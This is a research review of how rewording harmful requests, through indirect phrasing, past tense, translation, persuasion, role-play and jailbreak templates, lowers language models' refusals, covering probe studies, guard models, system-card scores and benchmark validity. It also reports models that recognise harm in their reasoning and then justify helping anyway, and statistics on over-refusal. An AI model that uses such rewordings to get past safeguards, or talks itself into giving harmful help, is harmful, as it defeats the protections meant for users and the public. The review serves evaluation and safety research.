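Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have hidden harmful content that came later, while Golchin and Wetter allowed 4,096. The shorter limit could particularly affect requests set in an invented world, because a model might describe the scene first. But a cut-off answer would count as a refusal only if the judge mistook a long introduction for avoidance. For GPT-4o, hypothetical questions that drew neither a refusal nor a harmful answer made up about 6% of the total, so restoring the missing text could add only about 6 points.

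However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured ASR on HarmBench fell as answers became longer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that this is odd, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless. A more likely explanation is that judges make different errors on long answers.

Experiments by Eiras and colleagues support this. When they added a long harmless passage to each answer, the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 24%, and reached 94% with the longest additions. WildGuard missed every harmful answer, but ShieldGemma missed fewer than before. A high length limit can therefore let a model produce more harmful content while making some judges less likely to detect it.

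The age of the models explains even less of the gap between the two 2026 studies, because the gap appears in the three models both studies tested. Model age may matter more for translation. In 2023, translating requests into languages with little online text succeeded about 79% of the time against GPT-4, while Zhou and colleagues' Chinese translations succeeded 6.2% of the time against GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this difference to improved safety on translated requests. But Chinese has far more training text than the languages in the 2023 study, so the two figures don't measure progress on the same task.

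The choice of models can still change a study's conclusion. Andriushchenko and Flammarion would have concluded that the future tense hardly matters if they had tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it defeats refusal training almost completely if they had tested only R2D2.

All three main studies tested GPT-4o, though not necessarily the same version. The table compares the studies' designs and gives GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) on the first attempt after rewording.

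| | Golchin and Wetter | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Alarming words and real-world setting | Tense, and instructions became questions | Phrasing, language or directness |
| Check on purpose | Judge compares the answer with a statement of the original purpose | Judge compares the answer with the original request | Judge compares the answer, and separately the rewording, with the original |
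| Main judge | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Attempts per request | One for the main result, up to five in all | Up to 20 | One for each of five wordings |
| Answer limit | 4,096 tokens | Not stated | 256 tokens |
| Models | Ten, from 2024 to 2026 | Ten, mostly from 2024 | Five, from 2024 and 2025 |
| GPT-4o's ASR, first attempt | 85% | 57% | 4% to 7%, depending on the rewording |

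## Whether models recognise harm in reworded requests they answer

Counting harmful answers shows how often a rewording works, but not why. Suppose a model refuses a blunt request for a guide to sneaking into a cinema, then answers a softer version. It may have failed to recognise the harm in the softer version, or recognised it and answered anyway.

If a model answers a reworded request because it missed the harm, its recognition depends on wording, and its refusal rate on the published prompts overstates how well it identifies what a request is for. If it recognised the harm, the refusal rate mostly measures how reliably recognition leads to refusal when the phrasing is familiar. The keyword view predicts that the model will miss the harm, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view is compatible with a model that recognises the harm but never learned to refuse it in that phrasing. A model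 might also recognise a possible harm and reasonably judge it too small to justify refusal, which isn't a fault.

The remedy also depends on whether the model recognises the harm in a reworded request. If it doesn't, the developer needs to train it on harmful and harmless requests in many wordings. If it does but still answers, the developer could strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, or block requests whenever the model's internal signal of harm is high.

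### Reading a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers, called activations, encode the information the model has extracted from the text so far.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. One way to build a probe is to average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and check which average a new request's activations are closer to. The difference between the two averages is a direction that researchers can add to the activations while the model runs. This is called steering, and it tests whether the direction affects what the model does.

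Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took readings from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token before the reply, which belongs to the fixed text that a chat program adds after each request. For activations h, with averages μ₊ for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₋ for harmless ones that it answered, the score is

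cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)

averaged over the layers. A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues then scored the requests that the models had handled wrongly. At the end of the request, a model's internal states for harmful requests it had answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests it had refused mostly resembled those for other harmless ones. Just before the reply, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused the request. The researchers conclude that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

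Their steering experiment is better evidence for this than the grouping. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harm direction changed many replies from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Without the added question, steering along either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, with refusal rates of up to 94% for the harm direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harm direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

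Zhao and colleagues' group of answered harmful requests may include many that the models did not really comply with. To find enough answered requests, they also ran the models without the text that normally follows a request, which lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this on 18 models and found that most replies became incoherent. For Llama 3, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model really complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

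### What a harm probe may have learned instead

Zhao and colleagues took most of their harmful examples from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and most of their harmless ones from ordinary instructions. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by vocabulary alone. If the probe's score fell on a softened request, the model might not have recognised the harm, or the request might have lacked the words the probe relied on.

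Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.98 to harmful prompts without any listed trigger word and 0.23 to harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so it wasn't just detecting those words. But the harmful prompts were still blunt AdvBench requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) matches requests more closely, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones that have nearly the same sentence structure, such as a request to handle an employer's money honestly. This removes differences in style, but some words must still differ to change the purpose, and a probe can learn to detect those words.

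A probe can also detect whether the model is about to refuse. In the original recipe, the model had refused every harmful example and answered every harmless one, so harm and refusal always occurred together. A probe that detects upcoming refusal may look very accurate, but it can't identify requests that the model recognises as harmful and answers anyway, because its score falls whenever the model is about to answer.

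### Separating harm, wording and planned refusal

Mishra and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 ways of reading activations, which varied in the type of probe, the examples used to train it and where the activations were read.

Their main test for planned refusal uses requests on which two models disagree. Let π_A be the chance that model A's score is higher for a request that A refused and B answered than for one that A answered and B refused. Define π_B in the same way for B. They then compute

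Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models' scores reflect the same judgement of the request, Π is zero. For example, if a shared score puts A's refusals higher 70% of the time, it puts B's refusals higher only 30% of the time, and the two rates add up to 1. If each model's score puts its own refusals higher 70% of the time, the rates add up to 1.4 and Π is 0.4.

For the original probe, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For the probability that a model would open its reply with a refusal, a direct measure of its plan, it was 0.45. The low value at the end of the request supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that this position contains little information about the model's own decision. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Π would also be zero if all the models shared the same tendency to refuse.

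To test whether the probes detected more than wording, Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the text. The simplest used TF-IDF, which counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to those that appear in few prompts. Others used sentence embeddings from a small language model. If a probe can't outperform these classifiers, its accuracy is not evidence that the model understood more than the request's wording.

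The comparison used 2,248 harmful and harmless requests, reworded so that the surface pointed to the wrong answer. Each method was measured by how often it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. At the end of the request, the original probe had a median of 62%, compared with 75% for TF-IDF, and TF-IDF did better in every model. TF-IDF had 20 times as many training examples, but giving the probe that many raised its result only to 65%. Probes with a more flexible design reached 81%, about the same as the best embedding classifier.

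The signal of harm at the end of the request partly survives rewording, but overall it is no better than what a small text classifier can extract. If models understood the harm in reworded requests well and merely failed to act on it, we would expect the signal to do better than the classifier.

For each model, Mishra and colleagues set the probe to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The original probe caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts when read just before the reply, compared with 23% when read at the end of the request. The models' own refusals caught 32%. Just before the reply, the probe's median gain over the same model's refusals was about 7 points, less than the 12-point gap between the two medians.

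But this extra 7 points probably came from measuring the model's plan to refuse in more detail than a yes-or-no refusal shows. Probes built to detect refusal did just as well. One linear probe had an 8-point gain when trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, but a 2.5-point loss when trained on 2,000 of each. More examples should have helped if it was detecting harm. None of the 38 methods clearly beat the model's own refusals without also tracking them.

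Much of the gain may also come from the study's method of counting refusals, which relied on matching stock phrases. When an outside language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as "answers", only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that the method had missed. The study therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests about requests that models answer harmfully.

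### Results by type of rewording

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of rewording. The table gives the median refusal rate for each kind and, for the harmful prompts, how many of the checked "answers" gave harmful help.

| Prompts | Number | Refused | Harmful help in checked "answers" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, with surface changes such as slang or misspelling | 662 | 65% | 4 of 45 |
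| Harmful, with a persuasive argument | 750 | 5% | 4 of 45 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 300 | 24% | 5 of 45 |
| Harmless, inside a jailbreak | 300 | 4% | Not checked |
| Harmless, with alarming words added | 236 | 4% | Not checked |

The models refused 94% of plain harmful requests in a separate test set. Surface changes affected the original probe only slightly once it had enough training examples. Persuasion lowered the probe's accuracy in all 15 models, even with more examples. So when a model answers a request reworded with a persuasive argument, it may recognise less harm in that request than in the plain version.

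In one important exception, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class was as accurate on persuasive prompts as on the plain versions. The embedding classifiers were less accurate on the persuasive prompts, and the probe was more accurate than the comparable classifier in every model. The activations therefore contain some information about harm in persuasive requests that a small text model misses. This doesn't show that the models use that information, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the answer, and Mishra and colleagues did not steer the models with this probe.

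At its normal threshold, the original probe performed close to chance on requests inside jailbreaks. In Gemma-3-12B, it flagged 89% of the harmful requests but also 79% of the harmless ones. In Qwen3-32B, it flagged 20% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Both patterns suggest that it was responding mainly to the jailbreak text and very little to the request inside.

Models refused 4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Like the leading models' results on XSTest, this counts against the view that models refuse on the basis of keywords alone. Qwen3-8B declined one such prompt, which asked for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", but most models rarely refused prompts with this kind of phrase.

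Mishra and colleagues also used a commercial classifier, Jev, to check whether each request met a written definition of harm. It caught 67% of the harmful prompts while raising as many false alarms as the models' refusals did. The harm was still recognisable in most of the prompts, so a loss of harmful intent during rewording can't explain most of the models' failures. But at its normal threshold, Jev failed to flag 46% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged. Its developer, TypeSafe, hasn't published its size or training data, so it's hard to say what a model needs to recognise harm reliably in reworded requests.

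### How the signal changes as wording softens

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides better evidence about requests that a model actually answers. Karne prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a third set. For the cinema request, the indirect version might ask how somebody could end up watching a film without stopping at the ticket desk. Two language models checked that the three versions of each request asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

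Karne sent each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. Karne also ran every version through four guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, and set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B answers | 52.6% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 15% | 77% | 94% |
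| Qwen3Guard flags | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard flags | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard flags | 59% | 74% | 76% |

For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. In 297 of these cases, two separate graders both found at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request. These 297 are much clearer failures than most of the "answers" in the study by Mishra and colleagues.

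Karne then measured harm in Gemma's activations at the end of the request, following Zhao and colleagues. The unit was the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 units above the harmless average, depending on the version, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 units above it. When Gemma refused the blunt version of a request but answered a softer one, the reading for the softer version was on average 3.8 units lower.

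On this evidence, Gemma answers mainly because it detects less harm in the softer wording. About half of the indirect requests it answered still scored higher than 90% of the harmless prompts, which suggests that a faint signal of harm remains but is too weak to produce a refusal.

Karne's probe could be measuring bluntness as well as harm, and an experiment on Qwen3Guard makes this a serious possibility. Karne measured how the guard's activations changed between indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, then added that change to its activations for harmful requests that Gemma had answered. The guard flagged 96% of these requests, up from 26%, although their text was the same. Bluntness itself evidently makes Qwen3Guard more likely to flag a request. Karne didn't alter Gemma's activations, so it is unclear whether bluntness affects Gemma in the same way.

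Placing a harmful request inside a larger prompt without changing its wording seems to work differently from rewording it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that under role-play, the model's internal activity can still differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests at the point where the request appears, while the signal for refusal weakens just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with added character strings and jailbreak templates. In these cases the model may well register the harm but fail to refuse. However, the prompt still contains the blunt words, so a probe that had learned to detect only those words would give the same result.

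### What models say about the harm

A model's own statements are another source of evidence. OpenAI's o1 models often noted in their reasoning that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered it as history. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar failure in models trained further on ordinary reasoning tasks. Its title refers to sentences in which a model recognises that a request is harmful but finds a justification for helping. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also studies models whose reasoning overrides their own safety judgements.

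Written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why a model acts as it does, but it does affect whether the model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models and found that whether a model refused varied much less from run to run when its reasoning was held fixed. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

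A model's reasoning can indicate whether it recognised the harm in a request it answered. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful steps in reasoning, distinguishes a charitable guess about the user's intent from a decision that the task itself isn't harmful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) records separately whether the model, in its reasoning, calls a request harmful, treats it as hypothetical, or decides that no rule covers it. A model that writes "this is wrong, but I'll add a warning" has recognised the harm, while one that decides the request is only fiction may have noticed a warning sign and misjudged it, which is closer to missing the harm.

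An answer that never mentions harm doesn't show much about whether the model recognised it, because the model may have done so without saying it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* sorts harmful answers by whether they openly acknowledge the harm, but warns that this doesn't show what the model recognised internally.

The obvious test is to ask the model whether a request it answered could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues' version of this question would work well, but they used it on ordinary prompts, and there doesn't seem to be a published test on reworded requests that the same model had answered. The closest evidence comes from guard models, which are built to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 55% and Llama Guard 3 only 4%. A model can therefore miss the harm even when asked directly, though these results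 can't show how Gemma itself would have judged the requests.

Even a model that calls a request harmful may not refuse it. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for different kinds of harm while the models read harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for hate and harassment raised the share of requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of the requests. The direction for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the requests. However, steering is artificial, and the two effects usually rose together across all 11 kinds of harm.

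In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of a model's parameters, choosing those that helped it write harmful answers. The models then produced far less harmful text under attack but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Recognising harm and producing it therefore depend partly on different parameters. This doesn't show that a model recognises the harm while answering a reworded request.

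### What this means for the competing views

Karne's results support the keyword view, because softer wording lowered both Gemma's harm reading and its refusals. They also fit the view that refusal follows harm, because within every version, the requests Gemma refused had much higher harm readings than those it answered. Both views can be right if refusal depends on the model's judgement of harm and wording strongly affects that judgement. The remaining disagreement would mainly be about what to call a judgement of harm that changes so much with wording.

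Role-play and jailbreak templates give the strongest support to the view that refusal training fails to generalise, because harm signals often persist while refusal weakens. Past-tense requests may also fit this view, given how o1 reasoned about them, but none of these probe studies tested the past tense separately. The case for scoring models on several wordings holds whether or not models recognise the harm.

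None of the probe studies covers the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't read their activations. Karne also switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that had it, as did Mishra and colleagues, and a model that reasons first has more chance to recognise a disguised purpose. Mishra and colleagues took readings at only two places with fairly simple probes, so they could have missed a judgement spread across the whole request.

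If the main fault is missed harm, some evidence suggests that training can reduce it. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others. Before this training, it flagged 24% of the indirect test requests that Gemma answered. Training on the original wordings raised this to 42%, and training on all three versions raised it to 98%. But Qwen3Guard then also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm.

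Adding harmless requests at all three levels to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. Training the guard to detect harm despite soft wording was therefore fairly easy, but it also made the guard more likely to flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4% before any of this training.

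## Whether current models and newer evaluations have closed the gap

The largest drops under rewording were in models that are no longer the strongest. Golchin and Wetter's ten models include Gemini 3 Pro, and Said and Sani tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Karne's comparison of indirect, direct and blunt requests used Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model. No published experiment seems to have tested a leading commercial model of 2026 on the same harmful requests in both their original and softened wordings.

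Most of the evidence on current models comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish at release. Scores on direct requests are nearly perfect, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resists known attacks far better than its predecessor. But these results don't show whether softer wording still changes which requests the models will answer.

### Near-perfect scores on direct requests

Anthropic's test of single harmful requests became saturated in 2025, meaning that the leading models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The score is the share of requests to which a model responds harmlessly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.5 later reached 99.78%. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls the test saturated and treats the refusal rate on harmless requests as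 more informative. That rate rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

Outside tests can give results very different from Anthropic's 99.78%. Said and Sani found that Opus 4.5 answered only 40% of their direct English requests safely. Rewording can't explain the difference, because both tests used direct requests. Said and Sani's requests were often less serious or less familiar, and Anthropic's policies may allow some of the answers they counted as unsafe. The 99.78% therefore applies only to Anthropic's own prompts and definition of harm.

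Anthropic (2025) also tested Opus 4.5 on requests where the sender's purpose is unclear. These are closer to softened requests, but a separate set of prompts can't show how rewording a request changes the model's response. The same applies to the harder tests that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced for Claude Opus 4.6. A set can be harder because of its subjects, because the requests are more detailed or because their purpose is hidden, and only hidden purpose is relevant to rewording.

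The harder set may already be close to saturation too. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of the ordinary harmful requests and 99.14% of the harder ones. Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% on the ordinary requests, so Mythos Preview gave harmful answers to these about three times as often. Mythos Preview refused only 0.06% of harmless requests. Its results differed little across seven languages, which is some evidence that translating requests into those languages no longer makes much difference for Anthropic's models, at least on Anthropic's prompts.

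For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic again reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. But NeuralTrust, an AI security company, says the model remains more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups. If that is right, Opus 5 has the weakness that Golchin and Wetter found in older models, despite its high score on direct requests. NeuralTrust is paraphrasing, though, and doesn't say how large the difference is.

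Developers seem to have moved away from the public prompt sets. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for results on the benchmarks in their sample. Developers reported no results for any of these releases on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest or any other refusal benchmark in the sample. The sample didn't include AdvBench or StrongREJECT, so developers may still have reported results on those.

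The criticism of public prompt sets is less relevant to scores that developers publish from private tests, but those scores are also harder to check. People outside the company can't count the bomb requests in a private test, as they can in AdvBench.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI has also changed what its safety evaluations measure. Its *Evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader that checks whether a model produced unsafe output and, separately, whether it refused a harmless request. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. A refusal counts as safe, but so does a harmless alternative, such as explaining how to find cheap tickets to a user who asks how to sneak into a cinema.

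Like SORRY-Bench, this measure gives no credit for an apology followed by harmful instructions. It also accepts safe partial answers. But an incoherent answer can still count as safe, so a model can score well in languages it barely understands.

Nor does it solve the problem of keyword detection. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so a model that refuses whenever it meets an alarming word still gets full marks on every blunt harmful request. Suppose a share s of the harmful prompts is blunt and the model refuses all of those. If it responds safely to a share c of the softly worded ones, then

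safe completion rate = s + (1 − s) × c

If s = 90% and c = 40%, the model scores 94% even though it gives harmful answers to 60% of the soft requests. So the wording of the prompts matters as much under the new measure as under the old one.

OpenAI has also changed its prompts. Its earlier "Standard" tests had become relatively saturated, so it now reports results on conversations that represent difficult cases from real use of its products. It built these tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. The new prompts are probably less blunt than AdvBench's, since few requests that older models refused because of a keyword would qualify. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the conversations, so outsiders can't confirm this.

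Using real conversations also addresses part of Golchin and Wetter's complaint that benchmark prompts are unrealistic, because the prompts come from people who wanted something from a chatbot. However, OpenAI can include only the harmful conversations it identified, so the best-disguised ones may be missing.

GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across these tests. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* describes every category except gore as saturated, so these tests, which replaced a saturated one, may soon need to be replaced too.

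Another group of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring whether a model recognises harm without obvious cues. These tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the conversation as a whole can make it clear. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of them. A keyword detector should do badly here, so the gains suggest that Astra relies less on alarming words than its predecessor did. But these conversations give the model much more context than a softened one-line request does. OpenAI also doesn't pair them with explicit versions, which would show how much the missing cues still reduce Astra's performance.

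### GPT-6 Astra under attack

OpenAI's biology and jailbreak tests allow a rough comparison between ordinary harmful requests and disguised ones. For the jailbreak test, models such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to attack its own systems, generated a fixed set of prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of safe responses and, in the third row, the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI ran all these tests without the filters it adds to its products.

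| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology: severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Biology: requests with both good and bad uses | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| Biology: harmless requests | 98.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Jailbreaks: severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Jailbreaks: severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Jailbreaks: cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

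GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe biology requests but resisted only 10.3% of the jailbreaks on severe biology. A reader could not have inferred the second figure from the first. The 84-point difference exaggerates the weakness, because the attacking models designed the jailbreaks to beat earlier GPT models. This selection effect runs in the opposite direction to the one in StrongREJECT.

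The difference has almost disappeared for Astra, partly because Astra came after the other models. OpenAI could train it against the kinds of attack that had worked on its predecessors, and nobody had designed this set of prompts to beat Astra. OpenAI tried to allow for this by taking half the prompts in each category from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data.

The table doesn't separate the two halves, but the totals set a minimum for Astra's resistance to the unfamiliar attacks. If Astra resisted every familiar attack, a total of T% means that it resisted 2T − 100% of the unfamiliar ones. That works out to at least 83% for cybersecurity and 96% for severe biology. Robustness training evidently carried over to a new attacker, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion's retraining experiment couldn't show that it carries over to new kinds of rewording. However, both attackers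 were aiming at older models, and a jailbreak may add long instructions or false authority that an ordinary softened request lacks.

Attacks aimed at Astra itself are more effective. In another test, the attacking model can adjust its approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra improves on earlier models, but its worst-case results remain far from 100%, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. In its own searches, OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that got help with developing cyberattacks, and added further protections in response.

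Astra's gains in biology came with slightly more over-refusal. It wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's general tests, Astra improved on both harmful and harmless requests, so the trade-off isn't universal. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three, wrongly refused 4.2%, and OpenAI notes that some of its higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

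An outside organisation, SecureBio, found the same pattern with its own biology test, BioTIER. It tested the models together with their safeguards and counted answers without substance as refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, compared with 99%). The 82.9% is well below the 99.8% on OpenAI's severe requests, even though SecureBio's test included the extra safeguards. This difference doesn't measure inflation, because the two organisations wrote different requests and may disagree about which ones a model should refuse, but it does show how much a refusal score depends on who chose the prompts.

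### Whether refusal benchmarks agree with one another

If several benchmarks measure how well models refuse harmful requests, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues examined this using two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that measurements of the same concept agree, even when the methods differ. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different concepts agree less. For example, two arithmetic tests should rank a class of pupils similarly, and both rankings should differ more from that of a reading test.

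Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, from very small open models to GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest by what each benchmark's creators said it measured. The refusal group includes HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the harmful halves of XSTest and OR-Bench. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation, which is negative when models that rank high on one tend to rank low on the other.

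Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with others in the same group. The refusal benchmarks agreed much less often, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse than its rivals by choosing which refusal benchmark to report. Because refusal may have several parts, Desai and colleagues don't take the disagreement as proof that the benchmarks are badly built. A model could be strict about weapons and relaxed about legal advice, and benchmarks that weight these subjects differently would then rank it differently.

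Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal scores, after reversing the over-refusal scores so that higher was better. Cui and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation of the same kind within OR-Bench. In Desai and colleagues' data, the correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Newer models may be getting better at doing both, but with 27 models in one group and 26 in the other, the difference could be chance.

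Desai and colleagues also looked at individual prompts. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model handles a prompt correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is a trait of the model, such as its ability, and b is the difficulty of the prompt. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, first with one θ per model and then with a separate θ for each benchmark. Separate traits improved the predictions more for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks than for any other combination. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the gain was 0.062, compared with 0.021 between two refusal benchmarks.

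The 0.062 is compatible with refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones being separate skills, but also with a single refusal threshold that developers move up or down. If θ is a model's general readiness to refuse, a higher θ makes the model more likely to be right on a harmful prompt and less likely to be right on a harmless one. The formula can't represent this, because in it a higher θ always raises the chance of a correct result. Desai and colleagues recognise this limitation and reversed the scores of two other kinds of benchmark to get round it, but they mention no such step for over-refusal.

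They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks of the same concept did. One of the refusal tests, from SG-Bench, is multiple choice, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests in which models write free answers. This is a warning against measuring refusal by multiple choice. The broader statistical result is less convincing because the analysis covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, but only refusal benchmarks used a language model as the judge. The effect of using a judge is therefore hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal.

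High agreement between refusal benchmarks wouldn't have settled the dispute about keywords either. If every benchmark used blunt requests, a model that detected alarming words would score well on all of them, and the benchmarks would agree perfectly despite sharing this fault. The original method for testing validity, which Campbell and Fiske published in 1959, guards against this by measuring every concept with every method. For refusal, two of the methods could be blunt and soft wording, as in Kwon's two-by-two design.

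Researchers could then check which rankings correlate. If a model's rank on bluntly worded harmful requests predicted its rank on softly worded ones, the benchmark would be measuring something that holds up under rewording. If it mainly predicted how often the model refused harmless requests with alarming words, that would strongly support the keyword view. Desai and colleagues have released their results for every model and prompt and suggest running new benchmarks on some of the same models, so such a study could build on their data.

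### Whether public prompts have leaked into training

Because the popular prompt sets are public, developers may have trained models on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. A model could then score well because it has memorised the prompts.

If AdvBench's requests leak into training and a model learns to refuse them, it is behaving as its developers want on those requests, unlike a model that memorises the answers to a maths test and learns nothing useful. The score is inflated only because people take it as evidence of how the model handles other requests.

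Some older results suggest that leakage isn't the main reason for high scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests when Zou and colleagues had just written them, so those models can hardly have learned the set. The later models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment refused 82% of the requests in the original wording and nearly as many of the reworded ones. The 82% is lower than one would expect after heavy training on the original sentences.

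This is evidence against memorisation of exact sentences, but not against a looser kind of leakage. If a developer trains a model on thousands of new requests in the style of AdvBench, the model may handle any blunt one-line command well, including a paraphrase of an AdvBench request, and still fail on a request in another style. A search for copied text would not find this kind of leakage. It is also hard to distinguish this leakage from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation, that refusal training covers some phrasings and not others.

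Published rewordings can also leak into training data. Past-tense requests succeeded less often on the 2025 models that Li and colleagues tested than on GPT-4o. The newer models may recognise harm better, or their developers may have added past-tense examples to the training data after the 2024 paper. Testing the models with a new kind of rewording that no developer has seen would help to distinguish between these explanations.

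OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show how a new test can expose possible leakage, although they measure the ability to attack software, not refusal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known weaknesses in software. OpenAI suspected this score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the weakness it had been given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version from weaknesses disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on this version, and GPT-6 Sol fell from 81.7% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may come from the new weaknesses being harder to exploit rather than from leakage.

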